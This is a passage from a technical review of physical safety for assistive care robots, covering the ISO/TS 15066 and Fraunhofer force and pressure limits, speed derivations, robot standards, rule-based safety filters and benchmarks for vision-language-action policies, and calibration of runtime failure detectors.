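| Forehead | 130 / 100 | 130 / 110 | none / 130 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 / 50 | 110 / 30 | none / 70 |
| Breastbone | 140 / 90 | 120 / 70 | 280 / 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 / 60 | 140 / 40 | 220 / 80 |
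| Upper arm (deltoid) | 150 / 100 | 190 / 90 | 300 / 130 |
| Back of the weaker hand | 140 / 140 | 190 / 180 | 280 / 250 |

People tolerate more force in a brief impact than in slow pressing. ISO/TS 15066 therefore sets the impact limit at twice the pressing limit everywhere except the head, where it gives no impact limit. The Fraunhofer measurements support an impact limit close to twice the pressing limit for the hand, but only a third higher for the abdomen.

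The pressure limits for the jaw muscle differ by a factor of nearly four. Behrens and Pliske do not believe the Mainz pressures represent real pain thresholds. They note that the two laboratories' force readings agree much better, and that a South Korean study found pressures similar to their own. But their own pressure figures for pressing come from a control group of only 11 people, and both laboratories had to estimate the pressure where the sensor film did not cover the contact area. Until someone settles the disagreement, the lower figure is the safer choice for a robot that works near the face.

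Thresholds also vary widely between people. When the Fraunhofer team pressed a soft, blunt pad against the jaw muscle, the median threshold was 22 newtons, but the lowest was 3.9. Even a 5-newton limit on the force from a spoon would have been too high to protect that volunteer.

### Why the contact area matters

A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. If it touches an area $A$ with evenly spread pressure, the permitted force is

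$$F_{\text{allowed}} = \min\{p_{\max} A,\ F_{\max}\}.$$

If a rounded tool presses on one square centimetre of the jaw muscle, the pressure limit in ISO/TS 15066 would allow 110 newtons, so the lower force limit of 65 newtons applies. The Fraunhofer pressure limit allows only 30 newtons, less than half of what ISO/TS 15066 permits.

A large padded surface usually reaches the force limit before the pressure limit. The force limit protects deeper tissue, which a soft pad can overload without causing high pressure at the skin. The specification does not allow any sharp shapes on the robot, which would seem to rule out a fork.

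### From a force limit to a speed

To turn an impact limit into a speed, ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring between two masses, the robot and the part it hits. At the moment of greatest compression, the two masses move together and the spring has absorbed the energy of their closing motion:

$$\tfrac12\,\mu v^2 = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}, \qquad \frac1\mu = \frac1{m_{\text{robot}}} + \frac1{m_{\text{body}}}.$$

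Here $v$ is the closing speed, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and the masses are "effective" masses, which measure how much the robot and the body part each resist acceleration at the point of contact.

Consider a dressing robot that bumps someone's upper arm. DGUV gives a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre, or 30,000 newtons per metre. Suppose the robot's effective mass is 5 kilograms and the arm's is 3, so $\mu$ is 1.875. The specification's impact limit of 300 newtons then permits

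$$v = \frac{300}{\sqrt{30{,}000 \times 1.875}} \approx 1.26 \text{ metres per second}.$$

With the Fraunhofer limit of 130 newtons, the answer is 0.55.

The calculation assumes that the person's arm can recoil. If a bed rail prevents this, $\mu$ rises to the robot's full 5 kilograms, and the permitted speeds fall to 0.77 and 0.34 metres per second. The robot must also stop pushing after the impact, because the lower pressing limit applies to any force that remains. *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022) extends the specification's model to cover body parts trapped against surrounding structures.

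The robot's effective mass also changes with its posture. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two collaborative arms downwards onto a measuring device and found that the impact force varied by more than 100% across the workspace. The force was higher near the robot's base and near the table. A single speed limit will therefore be too high in some places or needlessly low in others.

A feeding robot would have to move more slowly. With a facial stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the Fraunhofer impact limit of 70 newtons, and effective masses of 4 kilograms each for the arm and the head, the formula gives a maximum speed of 0.18 metres per second, or 0.13 if the head is against a headrest. Both are well below the 0.25 metres per second that a policy might command for a spoon. These limits apply to a blunt blow to the jaw muscle and do not cover a metal edge hitting a tooth.

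### Only some safety measures count

Engineers check a robot by making it hit or squeeze a device that measures force and pressure. DGUV describes a fixed device with a spring and, for some body regions, a rubber pad to imitate soft tissue. The engineers use a risk assessment to choose which contacts to test. If the force or pressure is too high, they lower the robot's safety limits for speed or force. If that is not enough, they change the tool, for example by adding padding.

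During the measurement, engineers may rely only on limits that qualify as safety functions, which typically monitor the robot's torque, speed and position. DGUV asks that these functions meet category 3/PLd, a level of reliability defined in the standard for safety-related control systems. Engineers must switch off every other limit for the test or assume the worst values the robot could produce without it.

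Gentleness that a policy has learned by imitation does not count toward meeting the safety requirements, even if every demonstration was gentle. A filter based on camera images, such as the one that Nakamura and colleagues tested on bags of sweets, counts only if its makers can show that the cameras, software and computer together meet the required reliability. A simple torque monitor is much easier to qualify.

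DGUV also tells users to repeat the measurements whenever the program changes. Read literally, that could mean after every retraining of a policy, which would be impractical for a robot that learns from each intervention. The maker could instead test the highest speed and force that the safety functions allow. The result would apply to any new policy running under those functions, as long as the robot uses the same tool and doesn't touch different body parts.

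### The people and contacts left out

DGUV's guide covers industrial robots and expressly excludes household, service and medical ones. Its advice on the head is a poor fit for feeding robots, which have to put a utensil in the mouth several times a minute. Under the guide, designers should arrange the workplace so that the robot does not touch the head, and the eyes and larynx must never be points of contact.

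The table of limits covers only three points on the head, the forehead, temple and jaw muscle, and has no values for the lips, gums, teeth or palate. Teams that build feeding robots therefore have to choose their own force thresholds, as researchers at the University of Washington did. The limits for the neck, which matter when a robot pulls a collar over someone's head, are poorly supported. The Fraunhofer team's doctors judged tests on the neck muscle too dangerous, so Behrens and Pliske estimated its limits by comparison with the jaw muscle.

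The volunteers also differed from many care recipients, because the Fraunhofer study took only people of working age and excluded anyone with a medical condition that might cause complications or distort the results. Fragile skin can tear when something drags across it, but the machine pressed straight in and measured force along one axis. Behrens and colleagues think straight pressure is probably the main cause of mechanical pain. That may be true of healthy skin, but it may not help much in predicting when skin will tear.

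Harm also depends on how long the contact lasts. A test in which the force rises by 2 to 5 newtons a second reaches 65 newtons in about 13 to 33 seconds. A strap or a robot's forearm might press on the same place for much longer, and prolonged pressure can damage tissue at a level that was painless at first. A healthy person would become uncomfortable and shift position, but someone with no feeling in their legs may not notice the pressure.

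Spasms change the speed calculation too. The Fraunhofer volunteers stood relaxed, with the body part strapped in place. A muscle in spasm is stiffer, and if $k$ is four times as large, the permitted speed halves. A spasm can also throw an arm towards the robot and increase the closing speed.

Some of the guidance also depends on people being able to escape. For impacts in open space, DGUV says engineers need not expect a lasting clamping force, because the person will dodge. It requires a way for a trapped person to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. Someone with a high spinal cord injury may be unable to dodge or use such a switch. For such users, designers would have to treat many impacts in open space as clamping and provide a release that works by voice, breath or some other movement the person can make.

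### Rules for factories, homes and humanoids

DGUV explains that collaborative robot systems fall under the EU's Machinery Directive, which requires a risk assessment, a declaration of conformity and a CE mark. If a maker follows the relevant harmonized standards, the authorities presume that the machine meets the directive's requirements. A certificate for the arm alone is not enough, because the assessment covers the whole system, including the tool and whatever the robot carries.

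ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011 in early 2025 (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). OEM Magazine reports that the new version incorporates the collaborative-robot requirements of ISO/TS 15066, makes requirements for safety functions explicit and adds cybersecurity requirements. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says that one aim of the new version is to include verified contact limits. The standard still covers industrial robots, not robots that help people at home.

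ISO 13482 comes closer, since its 2014 edition covers personal care robots. Its planned replacement covers service robots in personal and commercial use, and was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The replacement accounts for physical contact between people and robots but excludes medical applications, so the maker of a feeding or bathing robot has to establish early whether regulators will treat it as a medical device. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), an earlier draft of the revision, also contains no requirements for transporting people, which could leave out a robot that carries someone from bed to a chair. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists the revision under both the Machinery Directive and its successor, Regulation 2023/1230.

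Cutting the power stops a fixed arm, but it may make a two-legged humanoid fall on the person it is helping. The engineering association IEEE (2025) reports that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable when standing still. A new standard for robots that must actively balance, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. It is limited to workplaces closed to the public, so it will not cover a humanoid helping someone at home. For other settings, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

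Researchers have not given standards much attention either. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards, cybersecurity or social and ethical questions. Sárosi found that researchers' use of key safety standards lagged behind the technology. The review covers humanoids, so it is only indirect evidence about feeding arms and bathing robots.

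### What newtons leave out

The best argument for fixed limits is that other people can check them. An inspector with a spring and a force sensor can test a robot without access to its training data. A torque monitor can enforce a force limit even when the robot's vision system misclassifies a cheek as a pillow. Behrens and colleagues ask whether limits based on pain are too strict for factories, because they make robots slow, and suggest discussing limits based on the onset of injury. Injury-based limits would be hard to defend for care recipients, because nobody has measured the injury threshold of the people most likely to be hurt.

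But force and pressure are only part of what makes an action harmful. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, the robot safety specialist Nelson Shea says that a force-limited robot handling a knife is still unacceptable without guarding. Like the mug of hot tea, the knife makes an otherwise safe movement dangerous. A gentle tug can pull out a feeding tube, and a robot can harm someone without touching them by handing them the wrong tablets.

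A pain limit can also prevent useful movements. Stretching a stiff shoulder may hurt a little and still be part of the treatment, if the person has agreed to it and can ask for it to stop. The same force is a fault if the robot has caught a sleeve on the person's elbow. A torque monitor would stop both movements at the same reading, so the system also needs information about what the robot is doing and what the person has agreed to.

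## Tests of written safety rules in simulated homes

Unlike a simple force limit, a written rule can depend on what the robot is holding, who is nearby and what has already happened. An engineer, a carer or a language model can draft the rule, and researchers can then test a simulated robot against it thousands of times without hurting anyone.

### One rule for the spoon

Consider the rule "within 10 centimetres of the face, stay below 0.1 metres per second until contact". Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules of this kind, about measurements that change over time. If $d$ is the distance from the spoon to the face and $v$ is the spoon's speed, the rule becomes

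$$\varphi = \big(d \ge 0.10 \ \lor\ v \le 0.10\big)\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{contact}.$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so the condition in brackets holds if the spoon is far enough away or slow enough. $\mathbf{W}$ ("weak until") requires that condition at every moment until contact, or until the end of the recording if there is no contact. The ordinary "until" would also require eventual contact, so the robot would break the rule whenever the person refused the food.

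A program can score a recording by its satisfaction margin, which is positive if the recording satisfies the rule and negative if it does not. The size of the margin shows how close the robot came to the boundary, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, explain. Each condition's margin is the gap between the measurement and its threshold, here divided by the threshold so that distances and speeds are comparable. An "or" takes the larger of its two margins, because one satisfied condition is enough. A requirement that covers many steps takes the smallest margin among them:

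$$\rho = \min_{t\,<\,t_{\text{contact}}}\ \max\left\{\frac{d_t - 0.10}{0.10},\ \frac{0.10 - v_t}{0.10}\right\}.$$

Suppose a sensor records the spoon's approach every half second.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance margin | Speed margin | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
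| 1.5 | 0.025 | 0.06 | −0.75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.0 | contact | | | | |

The smallest number in the last column is 0.1, so this recording satisfies the rule. But the spoon was still moving at 0.12 metres per second when it was 1 centimetre outside the zone. If it slowed down steadily, it entered the zone at about 0.11 metres per second and took another sixth of a second to get below the limit. A sensor taking ten readings a second would have detected this and given a margin of −0.04.

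The rule also stops applying at contact, so the robot could then push the spoon in or pull it out at any speed and still get a perfect score.

### Rules drafted for a particular room

E²-CARE, a system by Wu and colleagues, is the most complete attempt so far to write safety rules for physical care. A person writes some of the rules in advance, and a language model drafts the rest for the room and the task.

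The system first builds a scene graph, a map whose nodes are objects, rooms, people and the parts of the robot. Each node has a shape and a description, and the links between nodes record relations such as "in", "next to" or "touching". If the robot picks up a knife, the knife becomes part of the robot in the graph. The language model removes anything irrelevant to the task, such as the bathroom when the task is feeding, and a conventional planner chooses a sequence of skills.

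The system then writes the constraints for each skill in a fixed format with five parts:

$$c = (s,\ o,\ r,\ m,\ \theta).$$

Here $s$ is a part of the robot, $o$ is something in the scene, $r$ is the quantity to measure, $m$ is the kind of limit and $\theta$ is the number. The 10-centimetre limit for a robot with a knife becomes (robot, human, distance, keep-distance, 0.1). For someone who eats in front of the television, the language model might add (robot, {human, TV}, region, outside-region, 0.1), which keeps the arm out of their line of sight. Each tuple converts directly into a function $h$ for a safety filter based on control barrier functions.

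People fix the hard constraints in advance, including joint limits, collision avoidance and minimum distances from people. The language model drafts only the soft constraints, which the filter may relax. A mistake by the language model therefore cannot remove the minimum distance from a person, though it could still make the robot stop or take an odd route.

The published formula has two weaknesses. It weights all soft constraints equally, although a blocked television matters less than most other things that can go wrong. The filter also caps how far it can change the policy's command. If a command is bad enough, no correction within the cap can satisfy the hard constraints, and the filter has no solution.

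The main measurements in the format are distance, region, orientation and velocity. Force is not among them, so the language model cannot write a rule such as "press no harder than 5 newtons". On the real robots, Wu and colleagues handled force separately, with a compliant controller for contact and an emergency stop above a preset threshold. Adding force to the format might not be enough, since Zhang and colleagues say in their survey of contact-rich tasks that current models still misinterpret limits on force, region and tolerance.

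E²-CARE does not use temporal logic either. Its constraints apply throughout a skill, and Wu and colleagues leave conditions such as "until" to future work. The spoon rule would therefore need one skill for the approach and another for the transfer of food.

Drafting the constraints takes about two seconds and happens once per skill. The filter runs in a fraction of a millisecond, and a separate detector tracks people continuously. But if a visitor puts a hot mug beside the plate halfway through a skill, the robot has no rule about the mug until the next skill begins.

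### Results from 130 simulated homes

Wu and colleagues first tested only the drafting of constraints, giving the system a perfect scene graph. Three annotators had labelled the correct constraints for each situation. The system found 94.8% of them for feeding, 92.1% for preparing meals, 90.0% for bathing and 89.0% for grooming. Between 86% and 91% of the constraints it proposed were valid. This test cannot reveal a constraint that the annotators also overlooked.

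They then ran the whole system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. The table gives the percentage of time steps at which a simulated Kinova arm satisfied every constraint. "Fixed rules" is an earlier filter with a preset list of constraints.

| Scenario | E²-CARE with perfect perception | E²-CARE | Fixed rules | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
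| Feeding, television on | 100.0 | 96.1 | 42.3 | 34.8 |
| Feeding, others at the table | 95.2 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 35.8 |
| Cooking near the care recipient | 100.0 | 92.0 | 69.2 | 45.8 |
| Cooking with a carer present | 89.1 | 82.8 | 45.8 | 30.7 |
| Bathing on a bathtub chair | 83.1 | 75.2 | 54.6 | 33.6 |
| Bathing in bed | 73.5 | 65.9 | 43.7 | 41.6 |
| Combing hair, television on | 96.6 | 87.0 | 59.8 | 38.4 |
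| Combing hair during a conversation | 95.7 | 85.3 | 47.3 | 33.3 |

E²-CARE did best on the tasks with the least contact. For bathing in bed, it broke at least one constraint about a third of the time, and about a quarter of the time even with perfect perception. The range given in the paper's text, 82.8% to 96.1%, excludes both bathing scenarios.

It is hard to judge danger from these percentages, because a step counts as a failure whether the robot blocks the television or comes too close to someone's face. This may also make the fixed rules look worse than they are, since the older filter had no constraint about televisions. But even the best result, 96.1%, would mean about eight steps with a violation while feeding someone a mouthful that takes 200 steps. The paper does not give a separate figure for the hard constraints, which a care provider would need.

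Success also depended on the robot arm. A UR5, an industrial arm, satisfied all the constraints about 80% of the time. Two arms with more limited movement, a WidowX 250 and a six-joint Kinova, did so only about 55% of the time, because some constraints were physically hard for them to meet.

Only five people, aged 20 to 26, took part in each scenario of the user study. They rated the robot on seven-point scales for perceived safety, appropriate behaviour and satisfaction. When the robot fed them at a shared table, participants rated E²-CARE significantly higher on all three scales than the same robot without the constraints. The feeding skills came from an existing library of programmed movements.

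The study used imitation learning only for meal preparation. The researchers recorded 300 demonstrations of cutting and peeling and used them to adapt π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The filter turned the blade away when someone approached, and participants gave the robot high ratings. For safety reasons, the researchers did not run the unconstrained version with sharp tools, so the study has no comparison for the one task in which the robot had learned from demonstrations. The ratings measure how safe participants felt, and people can feel safe even when a robot gets too close.

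### Counting violations as well as successes

Researchers have usually tested vision-language-action models by measuring how often the robot completes its task. Some safety benchmarks instead consist of questions about hazards. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 ASIMOV benchmark as one of these, using text and images without a robot carrying out any actions. A model can recognise that a knife is dangerous and still produce movements that knock it off the table. Since 2025, several groups have therefore built tests that count violations while a simulated robot moves.

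Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, built Safety-CHORES, in which a mobile robot looks for objects, picks them up or fetches them. They drew on 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and wrote rules for five kinds of hazard:

- tight corners where the robot gets stuck;
- obstacles that it has seen but that are now out of view;
- fragile objects near the target;
- precariously placed objects, such as a knife on a table edge;
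- dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

Each violation adds one point to a run's cost. SafeVLA takes a policy trained by imitation and trains it further by trial and error, with a limit on its average cost. The main baseline, FLaRe, had the same kind of extra training but aimed only at completing tasks. When fetching objects, FLaRe succeeded 60.5% of the time with an average cost of 43.4 per run, and SafeVLA succeeded 63.7% of the time with a cost of 8.1. Across the three tasks, the total cost fell by 84%. On impossible tasks, FLaRe's cost rose to 71.7, while SafeVLA's was 2.2. This result is useful because a robot that cannot find an object should still search for it safely.

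Eight violations per errand is still a lot. The researchers set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's violations, or about 8.7 for fetching, and the policy was just under that. Another table in the paper gives the policy's figure as 9.0, which is slightly over. Meeting a limit like this shows that a policy is safer than a reckless one, but the limit isn't based on what a person could tolerate.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) reports 57% lower cost than SafeVLA, averaged over five benchmarks, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. The method distinguishes situations where the robot can stay safe from those where it needs to recover. It also replaces hand-labelled costs with scores that a vision-language model assigns from a written rubric. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves further from hand-written costs by training policies on collisions predicted by a video world model. Both approaches save labelling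 work, but what counts as "unsafe" then depends partly on another network's output.

### Safe because it did nothing

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used temporal logic to test seven existing policies against rules built from ten templates in eight categories. One rule requires a stable grip until release. Another forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching a clean bowl until it has cleaned its gripper. The logic uses yes-or-no facts at each step, so it records whether and when a policy broke a rule but gives no numerical margin like the one in the spoon example.

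On 50 tasks in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchens, the five policies tested broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of runs, depending on the policy. On LIBERO, a simpler set of tabletop tasks, seven policies did so in 3% to 27% of runs. Some runs that broke a rule still counted as successes under the usual scoring. When the robot was plating or serving food, successful runs had more violations per opportunity than runs overall.

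Huang and colleagues measure violations per opportunity, dividing the number of violations by the number of times a rule became relevant. Otherwise, a robot that never picked up a glass would get credit for never dropping one. By this measure, policies that succeeded more often also broke rules less often on LIBERO but not on RoboCasa365, although five policies are too few to establish a trend.

The researchers also tried telling a policy to be safe. With its normal instructions, a version of the GR00T N1.5 model succeeded in 43.9% of runs and broke a rule in 71.8%. A short safety prompt reduced these figures to 26.4% and 69.4%. A long prompt that listed all eight categories reduced them to 6.9% and 65.1%. The robot completed far fewer tasks and hardly became safer, so a carer should not expect "please be careful" to prevent unsafe behaviour. The researchers call this test exploratory, and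 other models may respond differently.

Peng and colleagues found a similar problem with inactivity when they tested policies in more than 23,000 runs on 200 household tasks. Policies without extra training looked safe in 78% to 83% of runs, mostly because they often didn't touch the relevant objects. In the runs where they did, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time.

The researchers then trained the policies on 8,000 demonstrations that had completed the task and passed the safety checks used in the test. After this training, π0.5 handled the objects in 84% of runs instead of 41%, and the share of those runs with a violation fell from 54% to 21%. The share of all runs with a violation fell only from about 22% to 18%, which understates the improvement because π0.5 handled the objects in about twice as many runs.

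Safe demonstrations clearly helped, but the trained policies still completed only 7.5% to 29.8% of tasks safely. In two of the six groups of tasks, no policy exceeded 2%. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not solve this, just as extra laps did not help in the racing-game experiments on compounding error.

### When the filter enforces the wrong rule

AEGIS, a system by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, shows how much can go wrong before a filter receives its constraint. It works in four steps:

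1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and names the one obstacle most likely to be in the way.
2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape.
3. The system wraps an ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the robot's gripper.
4. A control barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the first three steps are correct. They tested the system in 1,600 runs on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to LIBERO tasks. With the filter, π0.5 avoided collisions in 68.9% of runs, up from 17.1% without it, and completed the task in 67.5%, up from 57.8%.

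That is a large improvement, but nearly a third of runs still included a collision, because the conditions the proof assumes did not hold. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions to mistakes in naming or locating the obstacle, and to measurements that made it look smaller than it was. To remove stray points, the system discards the fifth of the measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which on a mug could include the handle. The filter also covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things.

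Avoiding an obstacle can also move the robot into a position the policy has not learned to handle. On the longest tasks, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 16.5% to 59.8% but lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues describe robots that cleared the obstacle, ended up higher than in most of the training data and then behaved erratically.

A drafted rule can fail even if perception is perfect. Suppose a language model turns "no hot drinks over a lap" into (gripper, lap, distance, keep-distance, 0.1), and the bottom of the mug is 8 centimetres below the gripper. When the gripper is 11 centimetres above the lap, $h$ is 0.01 and the rule is satisfied, but the mug is only 3 centimetres from the person's legs. E²-CARE should avoid this mistake because it treats a held tool as part of the robot. But tea can spill onto the lap from any height, so the rule should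 keep the mug out of the whole region above the lap instead of setting a minimum distance.

A rule can also have the wrong priority. In Wu and colleagues' example of feeding someone who is watching television, the speed limit of 0.1 (presumably metres per second) is a soft constraint, so the filter may let the arm exceed it to keep the screen visible. When a spoon is near someone's face, a designer would want the speed limit to take priority over the view of the screen.

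A therapist can read these rules and correct them. Checking the rules against recordings of good care would catch other mistakes, because a rule that skilled carers keep breaking is probably too strict. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of check with human demonstrations. Such a check would not catch rules that are too loose, because good demonstrations satisfy those too.

### Simulated people

Care researchers were using simulators before these benchmarks existed. Assistive Gym, from 2020, simulates a robot arm helping a person with tasks such as feeding, bathing and dressing. The 30 assistive homes in the E²-CARE tests came from RCareWorld, a 2022 simulator with homes designed around care. The newer benchmarks for vision-language-action models have better statistics and more carefully written rules, but they test kitchen work, tabletop tasks and errands. None of the four described here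 tests a robot that feeds, washes or dresses someone.

Simulated physics is one limit on which rules can be tested. Most of the manipulation safety benchmarks that Peng and colleagues compare treat objects as rigid. Their own benchmark adds liquids, and another from 2026, OopsieVerse, adds heat, which would make it possible to test a rule about hot tea. The comparison does not mention soft tissue. A simulation with a rigid cheek can show whether a spoon hits it and roughly where, but not whether the skin bruises or a wet cloth drags on it.

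Simulated people also react only as programmed, so they do not cough, stiffen or grab the spoon unless a developer has thought to include those reactions. A low violation rate over thousands of simulated meals therefore does not show that the rate would be low with real people.

The monitors in SafeManip also have an unrealistic advantage because they read exact object positions and contacts from the simulator. A robot in a home would have to estimate these with cameras and force sensors. Peng and colleagues also applied their rules to a real robot arm, and the results only partly agreed with the simulation.

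Simulation is still the best place to start testing for rare and dangerous events, such as a robot swinging a knife near a care recipient, because real tests could injure someone. There is little reason to try a policy with people if it fails in simulation. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, partly because a monitor checks only the rules that someone wrote. If no rule covers feeding tubes, a robot that pulls one out gets the same score as a robot that leaves it alone, however many simulations are run.

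Using existing hazard lists can reduce such omissions. Huang and colleagues based their categories on a US workplace-safety manual and the US food-hygiene code. Nurses' incident reports would be an obvious source for care robots.

Leaving hazards out of a simulation affects training as well as testing. When Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA's object-search policy in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, its average cost in the full test rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

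## Experiments on detecting failures while the robot acts

Failure detectors compare the robot's behaviour with recordings of earlier runs and raise an alarm when the current run looks abnormal. They can catch dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, which a monitor that only checks written rules would miss. In most of this research, "failure" means only that the robot did not complete its task. A feeding robot that delivers the food but presses too hard therefore counts as successful, so harmful runs can end up among the recordings that define normal behaviour.

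### What a detector can watch

An obvious warning sign is a scene unlike anything in the demonstrations. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, presented FAIL-Detect, whose best version trains a network to turn familiar observations into random-looking numbers from a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce larger numbers, so the warning score is

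$$s(o) = \lVert z(o)\rVert^2,$$

where $o$ is the observation (image features and the robot's pose) and $z(o)$ is the network's output.

However, a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) simulated two robots closing a box, then changed the box's size and proportions. The policy controlling the robots still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured how much the images differed from earlier ones raised a false alarm in all of those successful runs.

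Agia and colleagues' own system, Sentinel, checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan. Suppose a feeding policy plans two seconds of movement, carries out the first second and then plans again. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same second, so they should roughly agree. There may be several good ways to move, so Sentinel samples many plans each time and measures the distance $D$ between the two groups of samples. It adds these distances up as the run goes on:

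$$\eta = \sum_j D\big(\text{old plans}_j,\ \text{new plans}_j\big).$$

Checking for disagreement between sampled actions catches a robot that wavers between the mouth and the cheek, but misses one that moves steadily toward the ear. *RESETTLE* (2026), which also relies on this check, describes several failures missed because the sampled actions agreed. In one, a bowl got stuck against a drawer and the policy kept proposing similar actions, so the system never intervened.

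Sentinel therefore also sends a vision-language model a video of the run, a description of the task and its time limit, and asks whether the robot is making progress. The model needs the video. When Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a single image in the box task, it classified every run as a failure.

Other detectors use the policy's internal activations, the numbers that its network computes on the way to an action. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to distinguish the activations in successful runs from those in failed ones. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for failed runs by measuring how far the activations $f$ are from their average $\mu$ in the training data:

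$$s = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations normally vary together. If a single activation averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4 is four standard deviations away and scores 16. Seligmann and colleagues combine this with a cheaper disagreement test that compares one old plan with one new plan, and raise an alarm if either score is too high. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also combines two signals, unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions, to separate real failures from scenes that are merely new.

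These systems mostly rely on images, the robot's pose and its planned actions. In physical care, force may be the best signal, because a sleeve that is sliding and one that has caught on an elbow can look the same on camera. Xu and colleagues suggest that sound or touch could make detection faster. A fixed force threshold, like the one on the University of Washington's feeding robot, is already a simple detector. Developers could also learn a threshold from successful runs, but it would reflect the usual forces, which may not be safe. If the robot often tugs hard in those runs, hard tugging will not trigger an alarm.

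### Setting the alarm threshold

Every score needs a threshold, and many of these systems set it with conformal prediction, the method that Mootz and colleagues used to calibrate their safety filter. Suppose a feeding robot has delivered 99 mouthfuls successfully and its developers will accept false alarms in 5% of successful mouthfuls. They take the highest score from each mouthful and sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest. With $n$ runs and a target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest, where

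$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95\rceil = 95.$$

If the robot then delivers another successful mouthful under the same conditions, that mouthful's highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 mouthfuls. It can exceed the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit holds for any kind of score. It applies to the average over all the sets of 99 mouthfuls that the developers might have recorded. For one particular set, the long-run false alarm rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%.

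This calculation uses no failed runs, so it does not limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector that produced random numbers would also meet the 5% target, and would miss about 95% of failures. Agia and colleagues say that guaranteeing failure detection would require recordings of failures as well as successes. This requirement rules out such a guarantee for injuries.

Even a 5% false alarm rate is high for eating, since someone who takes 90 mouthfuls a day would get four or five false alarms. If one mouthful in 100 goes wrong and the detector catches 90% of those failures, about 85% of all alarms will be false. Limiting false alarms to one a week would require a target rate of one in 630, and at least 629 successful mouthfuls to calibrate the detector. Two detectors used together, each with a 5% target, can raise false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs.

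Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* let the threshold vary during the run, because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others. At step $t$ the alarm goes off if

$$s_t > \mu_t + h_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of the successful runs at that step and $h_t$ is a margin. This works less well when runs differ in length, and Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold for that reason. Meals have the same problem, since people chew and pause for different lengths of time.

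### Results on real robots

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on a mobile robot pushing a chair. They recorded 10 successful and 10 failed runs.

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation among sampled actions | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.7 s |
| Disagreement between old and new plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o watching video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
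| Sentinel (plan disagreement and video) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Catching 10 failures out of 10 is encouraging, but the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%. The researchers also calibrated the disagreement score on only 10 successful runs. Even setting the threshold at the highest score from those runs guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most one in 11. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 successful runs.

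Xu and colleagues tested their scores for detecting failures on a two-armed robot that folded a red towel and cleaned up a spill, with 50 test runs per setting. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged as failures. Guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 74% when the best-performing score was chosen separately for each setting. A robot in use would need one score chosen beforehand, so its accuracy would probably be lower. They also found that their scores sometimes depended more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. A feeding robot with that weakness might not detect someone turning their head.

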